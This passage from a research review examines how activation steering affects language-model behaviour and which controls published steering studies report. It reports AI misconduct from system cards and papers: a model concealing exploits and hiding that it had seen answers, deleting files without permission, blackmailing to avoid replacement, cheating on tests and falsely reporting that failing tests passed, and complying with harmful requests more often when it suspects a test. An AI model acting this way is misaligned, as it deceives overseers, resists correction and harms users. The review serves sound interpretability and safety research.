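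Peiris's proposed comparison would combine two sets of tools that Anthropic used on different episodes in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In two cases, an early version of the model concealed what it had done, once by writing an exploit that deleted itself and once by widening a confidence interval so that nobody would suspect it had seen the answer. Anthropic reports that SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these cases, but gives no emotion readings. For episodes in which the model failed repeatedly and then cheated, it gives emotion readings but no SAE features.

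Peiris suggests applying both tools to both kinds of episode:

| Episode | Missing measurement | Result that would favour the situation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Emotion vectors | They stay flat while concealment features are strongly active |
| Failure, then cheating | SAE features | Cheating features become active before the "desperate" vector or together with it |

The first result would show that monitoring emotions can miss concealment, which would be useful to know whatever the vectors represent. It would not show that desperation plays no part in blackmail, because concealment and blackmail can have different causes. The second result would be weaker evidence than Peiris suggests, because a cheating feature could become active first, as the model considers cheating, and desperation could still lead it to cheat.

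Both measurements are also correlational, and emotion readings can change without any change in behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two versions of a supportive message produced similar readings on seven of eight emotion probes, but one left behaviour at its baseline. A more direct test would build one vector from stories that vary the emotion in a fixed situation and another from stories that vary the situation with a fixed emotion, then steer with each. The Gemma 3 12B experiment did the first half of this test. Its result favours the emotion hypothesis, although a desperate tone may also make the same situation seem worse.

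### Peaceful and destructive

The Mythos Preview system card also contains a steering result that neither hypothesis obviously predicts. Anthropic's researchers took transcripts of programming sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive act, steered the model and let it continue.

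Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while vectors for frustration, paranoia and personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" reduced them. The vectors that reduced them also made the model more likely to stop and reason before acting, while the pleasant-emotion vectors made it less likely to do so. Anthropic had generally found that such reasoning reduced destructive actions.

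Anthropic scored each vector by subtracting the rate under negative steering from the rate under positive steering, which cancels any effect that both signs share. It had chosen these groups from a large panel, and the published comparison includes no random vectors. But the same pattern appeared without steering. Pleasant-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think.

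Anthropic found the result somewhat unexpected and suggests that negative emotions lead the model to ruminate, while positive ones push it to act. Peiris replies that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait, so their shared effect is easier to explain if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Both explanations came after the result. The situation hypothesis is especially flexible because, once a vector's effect is known, one can almost always find a situation that would explain it.

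The result rules out the simple view that unpleasant emotions make models misbehave and pleasant ones restrain them. It fits the blackmail result for nervousness, where reducing an unpleasant emotion also removed hesitation. It also weakens an objection by Goldenberg and Gross, who argue that Claude's vectors represent emotional concepts but do not reorganise its processing the way emotions reorganise people's. Steering changed how much the model reasons before acting, which is part of its processing.

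A related experiment complicates the use of opposite signs as a control. Steering in either direction along an "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped the model from searching for login credentials. With a negative sign, the model did not consider searching and used ordinary means. With a strong positive sign, it called the task unsafe and refused. The formula given earlier for separating the two parts of an effect would count this shared reduction as general disturbance, but recording refusals separately showed that the two signs worked in different ways.

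### Mood against task

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the dispute so far in *Breaking Bad*, which studied cheating on programming tasks with contradictory tests. They built a "task badness" vector from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, told without emotional words. They subtracted it and several related vectors from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, at a relative strength of 0.25, on a task where the model normally cheated in 97% of runs.

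| Vector subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Task badness | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Random | No change |

Nostalgia is a useful comparison because it has no obvious connection to cheating. Subtracting it lowered the cheating rate by 14 percentage points, so probably only part of desperation's 33-point effect is specific to that emotion. Subtracting the impossible-task vector had little more effect than subtracting nostalgia, which is evidence against the idea that representing a task as hopeless is enough to drive cheating.

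Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the task-badness vector into a mood part, which lies in the space spanned by 53 emotion vectors, and a task part orthogonal to it. Subtracting the mood part alone reduced cheating to 33%, and subtracting the task part alone reduced it to 70%. But they rescaled each part to the full strength of 0.25. The mood part holds 34% of the original vector's squared norm, so its strength in that vector is only 0.25 × √0.34, or 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the task part. The results therefore show that subtracting the mood part reduces cheating more at equal strength, but not how much each part contributed to the original effect.

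It cannot refute Peiris either, because if emotion vectors already carry information about situations, so does the mood part. But the task part, which contains nothing along those 53 vectors, still had some effect, so the emotion vectors do not capture everything that has an effect.

The curve for task badness falls steadily, from 97% to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0% at a strength of 0.5, but the reason for the fall changes. Up to 0.25, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests. At 0.5, it reported in 13 of 20 runs that failing tests had passed, which removed the reason to cheat. The model also solved an ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts at that strength, but this check could not detect these false reports because the ordinary tests did pass.

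### Goal, disposition or deliberation

Under moderate steering on the programming tasks, the model still tried to make the tests pass. With task badness subtracted, the runs without cheating continued with honest fixes until the submission limit. With it added, on a task where the model cheated less often without steering, the model noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. Moderate steering therefore changed the model's disposition, meaning how readily it broke a rule to reach the same goal. At the highest strength, the model had a false belief about its progress.

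The best explanation for the effect on destructive actions is that steering changed whether the model reasoned before acting. Researchers could test this by steering again while making the model reason either before every action or before none. If the "peaceful" vector then had no effect on destructive actions, its earlier effect came from changing whether the model reasoned first.

Blackmail is harder to classify because the scenario gives the model a reason to avoid replacement even without steering. Steering toward desperation may have strengthened that aim, or it may only have made the model more likely to pursue it through threats. If the aim is stronger, the model should also make more harmless attempts to stay in service, such as appealing to another manager, and the extra blackmail should disappear if an email says the replacement is cancelled.

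Steering toward high anger is the intervention most likely to have given Claude a new goal, since Claude gave up the leverage that might have saved it. It may have aimed to hurt the executive, or it may have lashed out without planning. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding a quiet option that would hurt the executive more than a company-wide email would, because a model that aimed to do harm would take that option.

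## Which published steering claims reported which controls

The studies described so far varied widely in their controls. Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban vectors with random vectors of similar size, while Arditi and colleagues called one direction necessary and sufficient for refusal without testing a random direction. Comparing the studies side by side shows which controls researchers usually run and whether they require more evidence for claims about values or goals.

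### What existing audits counted

No published audit seems to count how often steering papers report random vectors, placebo layers or the other controls. Two audits of interpretability research come closest.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They placed both on a three-step ladder: observing a correlation, intervening, and establishing what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. Steering and the word "mediates" are on the second step, while "encodes" and "represents" are on the third. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used wording from a higher step than their method (95% interval 44% to 63%). The share fell to 47.0% when they excused claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". Language models did most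 of the annotation, and seven models given the same claims agreed only moderately.

This audit measures wording, so a steering paper that says a model "represents honesty" counts as a mismatch whether or not it tested random vectors. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers stated the assumptions under which an intervention would identify a cause. None of the ten papers they reviewed had a section on these assumptions, and seven offered no test that could have falsified the claim. But they picked the ten by hand, and only one person coded them. In a second round, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which could hardly have revealed one.

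### Better-known claims about concepts and personas

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan, Chen and colleagues (2023) read concepts such as honesty, emotion and power-seeking from activations, then steered with the same directions. One of their experiments, on famous quotations that a model had memorised, included a random vector as a control. Steering away from memorisation made the model reproduce fewer quotations, while the random vector changed little. The control was useful because almost any disturbance might interrupt a recitation.

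The Golden Gate Bridge feature is probably the most famous steering result. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held this SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest natural value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Lin and Liu list the study among those without a falsification test. As with the wedding vector, the narrow claim that amplifying the feature makes the model talk about its subject barely needs one. Other features amplified the same way brought up their own subjects, which works as an informal unrelated-concept control.

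In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built contrastive vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from instructions that asked for the trait or for its opposite. They varied the layer and strength, checked general knowledge, and scored answers to questions they had not used to build the vectors. Xu used this method for some of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors that proved interchangeable, so a vector built this way can represent a broader category than its label suggests.

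*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) examines models that misbehave widely after narrow training. The researchers found SAE features that became more active in GPT-4o after such training, including one they called a toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the retrained model behave better. Because they tested addition and subtraction on different models, the two results can't be combined to separate a directional effect from general disturbance.

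### Test awareness in reasoning models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited weights instead of activations. They trained a probe to recognise passages in which a model suspects a test. Then they found the 800 feed-forward neurons whose input weights w pointed most nearly along the probe's direction m, and added αm to each:

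(w + αm)·x = w·x + α(m·x)

The edit's effect therefore depends on the neuron's input x, as with a ROME edit. Steering changed how often the models mentioned tests, but at first it had no significant effect on whether a judge thought the models had carried out harmful requests. Abdelnabi and Salem then wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real or an invented university, and counted any non-empty tool call as compliance. The table gives compliance rates for the real and invented versions.

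| Model | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% / 69.7% | 28.8% / 53.0% | 56.3% / 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% / 37.5% | 41.8% / 68.0% | 22.2% / 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% / 20.8% | 9.4% / 15.4% | 27.5% / 40.2% |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, positive and negative steering had opposite effects, so the direction probably mattered. More awareness of being tested led to more compliance, perhaps because a model that suspects a test assumes nobody will be harmed.

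Qwen3's result is more alarming but less well supported. Compliance roughly doubled when steering suppressed awareness and rose slightly, within the margin of error, when steering increased it. Korznikov and colleagues had found that random vectors alone can make models comply, so this result needed a control for the effect of disturbing the model's activations. The paper's third version reports no random or unrelated vectors and no coherence scores. The steering strengths also weren't matched, since positive coefficients stayed below 0.07 while negative ones could reach −0.35.

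As in ablation, a random vector would be a weak control here because x has almost no component along it, so α(m·x) would be tiny. Writing the probe direction for an unrelated concept into the same number of neurons would be a fairer comparison.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues built their vector from the original model, before they trained that model to write type hints during evaluations. The vector therefore cannot have picked up the habit they later used it to remove, though it could still suppress that habit in some other way.

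### Misalignment from a vector

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the same prompts and added the difference to the original model. On two sets of harmful requests, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers 23.3% and 35.3% of the time, up from zero.

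Steering with a comparison vector, built the same way from a model trained on secure code, produced no harmful answers, and 612 of the 613 responses were coherent. This is close to an ideal unrelated-concept control, because both vectors come from models retrained on code in the same format.

Cao and colleagues used the secure-code and insecure-code vectors at their natural norms, which weakens the comparison because the secure-code vector may be much shorter. In a separate test at other layers, cutting the insecure-code vector's strength from 2.5 to 1 lowered the harmful rate from 37.4% to 0.3%. A secure-code vector less than half as long could therefore have failed because of its length alone.

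In another experiment, which partly fills the gap, they rebuilt the insecure-code vector from its main directions and scaled the result back to the original norm. With one direction, none of the model's answers were both coherent and harmful. With ten, 13.4% were. A large norm was therefore not enough to produce such answers, unless the one-direction vector made the text incoherent, which the paper does not rule out.

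The layer comparison is harder to interpret. Steering layers 22 to 25 gave a rate of 33.6%, and steering only layers 24 and 25 gave 0.3%, but the second intervention added half as many vectors. The 33.6% also differs from the 23.3% in the main results, although the settings and prompts appear to be the same.

### The claims side by side

In the table, "yes" means the researchers reported the control for the main claim. "Partly" covers weaker forms, such as a single random vector, a match on something other than norm, or one sign only. "Not found" means the write-up lacks the control, and a dash means the question is open. The rows are ordered roughly from topics and skills, through truthfulness and refusal, to values, motives and goals. The maze row combines the paper and the blog post, and the emotion row refers to Anthropic's summary.

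| Claim | Random, equal norm | Unrelated concept | Ablation | Placebo layer | Graded, both signs | Coherence or skills | Frozen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues: anger, weddings | partly | – | – | – | partly | yes | – |
| Srivastav: Chinese and English | yes | – | yes | – | partly | partly | – |
| Templeton and colleagues: Golden Gate Bridge | – | partly | – | – | – | – | – |
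| Bush and colleagues: Sokoban plans | yes | – | – | partly | partly | yes | – |
| Bas and Novak: fifty behaviours | not found | – | – | – | partly | yes | – |
| Rimsky and colleagues: contrastive vectors | – | – | – | partly | partly | yes | – |
| Li and colleagues: truthfulness | partly | – | – | – | partly | yes | – |
| Luo and colleagues: anti-sycophancy | yes | not found | not found | not found | partly | yes | yes |
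| Arditi and colleagues: refusal | not found | – | yes | – | partly | yes | yes |
| Zou and colleagues: honesty, power | partly | – | – | – | partly | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues: persona vectors | – | – | – | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| OpenAI: toxic persona | – | partly | – | – | partly | yes | – |
| Cao and colleagues: misalignment | – | partly | – | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Yap: autonomy, tool use | not found | partly | – | partly | partly | – | – |
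| Raj: survival instinct, corrigibility | yes | partly | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Xu: ethical theories | yes | yes | – | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Mini and colleagues: maze goals | partly | partly | partly | not found | partly | partly | partly |
| Anthropic: evaluation awareness | partly | partly | – | – | partly | partly | not found |
| UK AI Security Institute: GLM-5 | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
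| Abdelnabi and Salem: test awareness | not found | not found | not found | partly | partly | not found | partly |
| Automated-grader vector | partly | not found | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Anthropic: emotions and blackmail | not found | partly | – | – | yes | not found | – |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues: task badness | yes | yes | – | – | partly | yes | – |

Checks on coherence or general skills are the most common control, with a full check in 14 of the 23 rows. Six rows have a full comparison with random vectors, four have a full frozen test, three have a full test of an unrelated or rival concept, and two have a full ablation. None has a full placebo layer. Because many cells are open and the sample was hand-picked, these counts are minimums and only weak evidence of rates in the field.

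This ranking makes sense because a steering method that ruins the output is useless, so coherence checks are relevant even in a purely practical paper. A placebo layer matters mainly when a paper claims that a particular layer is special. The study of drug names made that kind of claim and included the clearest example of a placebo layer.

Some useful controls have no column because hardly anyone runs them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends adding a constant to the score of the desired answer label instead of using the vector. If that works equally well, the vector may only be favouring a label. The paper also recommends steering on tasks the model already gets right at least 95% of the time, where a bias towards one answer will cause errors but a vector that improves reasoning should not.

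### What a "yes" can hide

A paper can report a control without using it to decide anything. The latest version of Pinto's study, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), includes an audit of its own controls. One registered test required a vector to change behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and to beat random vectors of equal norm, but the code checked only the first condition. The study compared its vectors with random ones at another stage, but not as part of this test.

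The number of control vectors also varies widely. Jung and colleagues used one random direction. It lowered the share of relationship-changing events by 6.6 and 7.8 points at their two highest strengths, but their steering effects relative to it were still about 18 to 34 points. Gao and colleagues used five random vectors, and their average effect for the original answer letters ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which vector they subtracted. Five vectors were enough to estimate that average but too few for a rank test.

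Error bars were also once rare. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues objected that earlier studies had ignored variation between inputs and may therefore have been too optimistic.

In several cases, people outside the original study ran the most revealing control. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the bookshelf vector that cast doubt on Anthropic's method, Wang and Veitch optimised random attention heads that Li and colleagues' approach would have excluded, and a reader ran the random-vector control for the automated-grader study. A claim may therefore have been tested even if the control is listed as "not found" in the original paper.

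### Are claims about values held to a higher standard?

The strictest rows in the table concern values or motives, but Luo and colleagues, Raj, and Xu all set out to study how to evaluate steering. Studies that set out to discover something about a model's motives don't have consistently stricter controls. For example, the emotion and test-awareness studies have fewer controls than Srivastav's work on choosing between Chinese and English.

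Claims about values need more controls than claims about style. Noise can produce what looks like a change in values, as the refusal experiments showed, and vectors for similar values tend to overlap. Xu measured this overlap by splitting the Kantian and utilitarian ethics vectors into a shared part and a distinguishing part. The distinguishing part held only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared norm. Xu's vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones overlapped much less.

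Xu also found a sign of this overlap that requires no judge. At the lower of two strengths, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors gave identical answers in a fifth to more than half of cases, depending on the model. Prompts asking for the two theories never gave identical answers. Any researcher with vectors for two rival values can run this check with little effort.

### Practical methods and causal claims

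Many steering papers offer a tool and make no claim about how a model represents a concept. For example, a paper can make the engineering claim that adding a vector reduces sycophantic answers without making the causal claim that the vector's direction represents sycophancy in the model and causes those answers. A developer who wants fewer sycophantic answers may not care which concept the vector represents, as long as it works on new prompts and does little damage.

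Joshi and colleagues attribute a general version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen tasks. This view even changes the purpose of random vectors. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method for making a model's outputs more varied, and its appendix treats random vectors as a competing method. If they had worked equally well, it would have made sense to use them, since they take no effort to build.

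To support an engineering claim, a study should show that the method beats simpler alternatives such as prompting, keeps working once its settings are frozen, and transfers to other models. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used a handful. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse, which random-vector controls on a single model could not have revealed.

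*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), an earlier version of Bas and Novak's study, advises developers not to choose a coefficient from the distance between positive and negative examples. This advice is based on correlational data and needs no theory of what the vectors represent. However, the data relate distance to steering quality, not to the best coefficient.

The wording audit gives some support to the argument for lighter controls. The average rate at which claims went beyond what the methods supported was 35% in papers on applications and 64% in papers on circuits, the groups of components said to carry out a task. Only seven of the 50 papers were about applications, so the difference is suggestive at best.

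Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if the method has found something that also matters there. They cite steering vectors that work less well on unfamiliar inputs and edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question. The warning is fair, but not every practical paper needs to identify a cause, because a developer can test the method in the situations where people will use it and retest it when those situations change.

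In Xu's preliminary tests, three vectors passed a usefulness rule by raising the intended ethics score, outperforming random vectors and keeping the answers coherent. However, they raised the score for the intended theory by almost the same amount as the score for its rival. They would be useful to someone who wanted any kind of moral reasoning, but someone who chose a vector labelled "Kantian" would not get distinctly Kantian advice.

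A paper that recommends steering to suppress evaluation awareness in safety tests needs the full set of controls for a causal claim, even though its purpose is practical. Hua and colleagues hope the method will make safety tests more reliable. Evaluators use these tests to predict what a model would do in deployment, where usually nobody can check its behaviour beforehand. The prediction therefore rests on a causal claim about what the vector changes.
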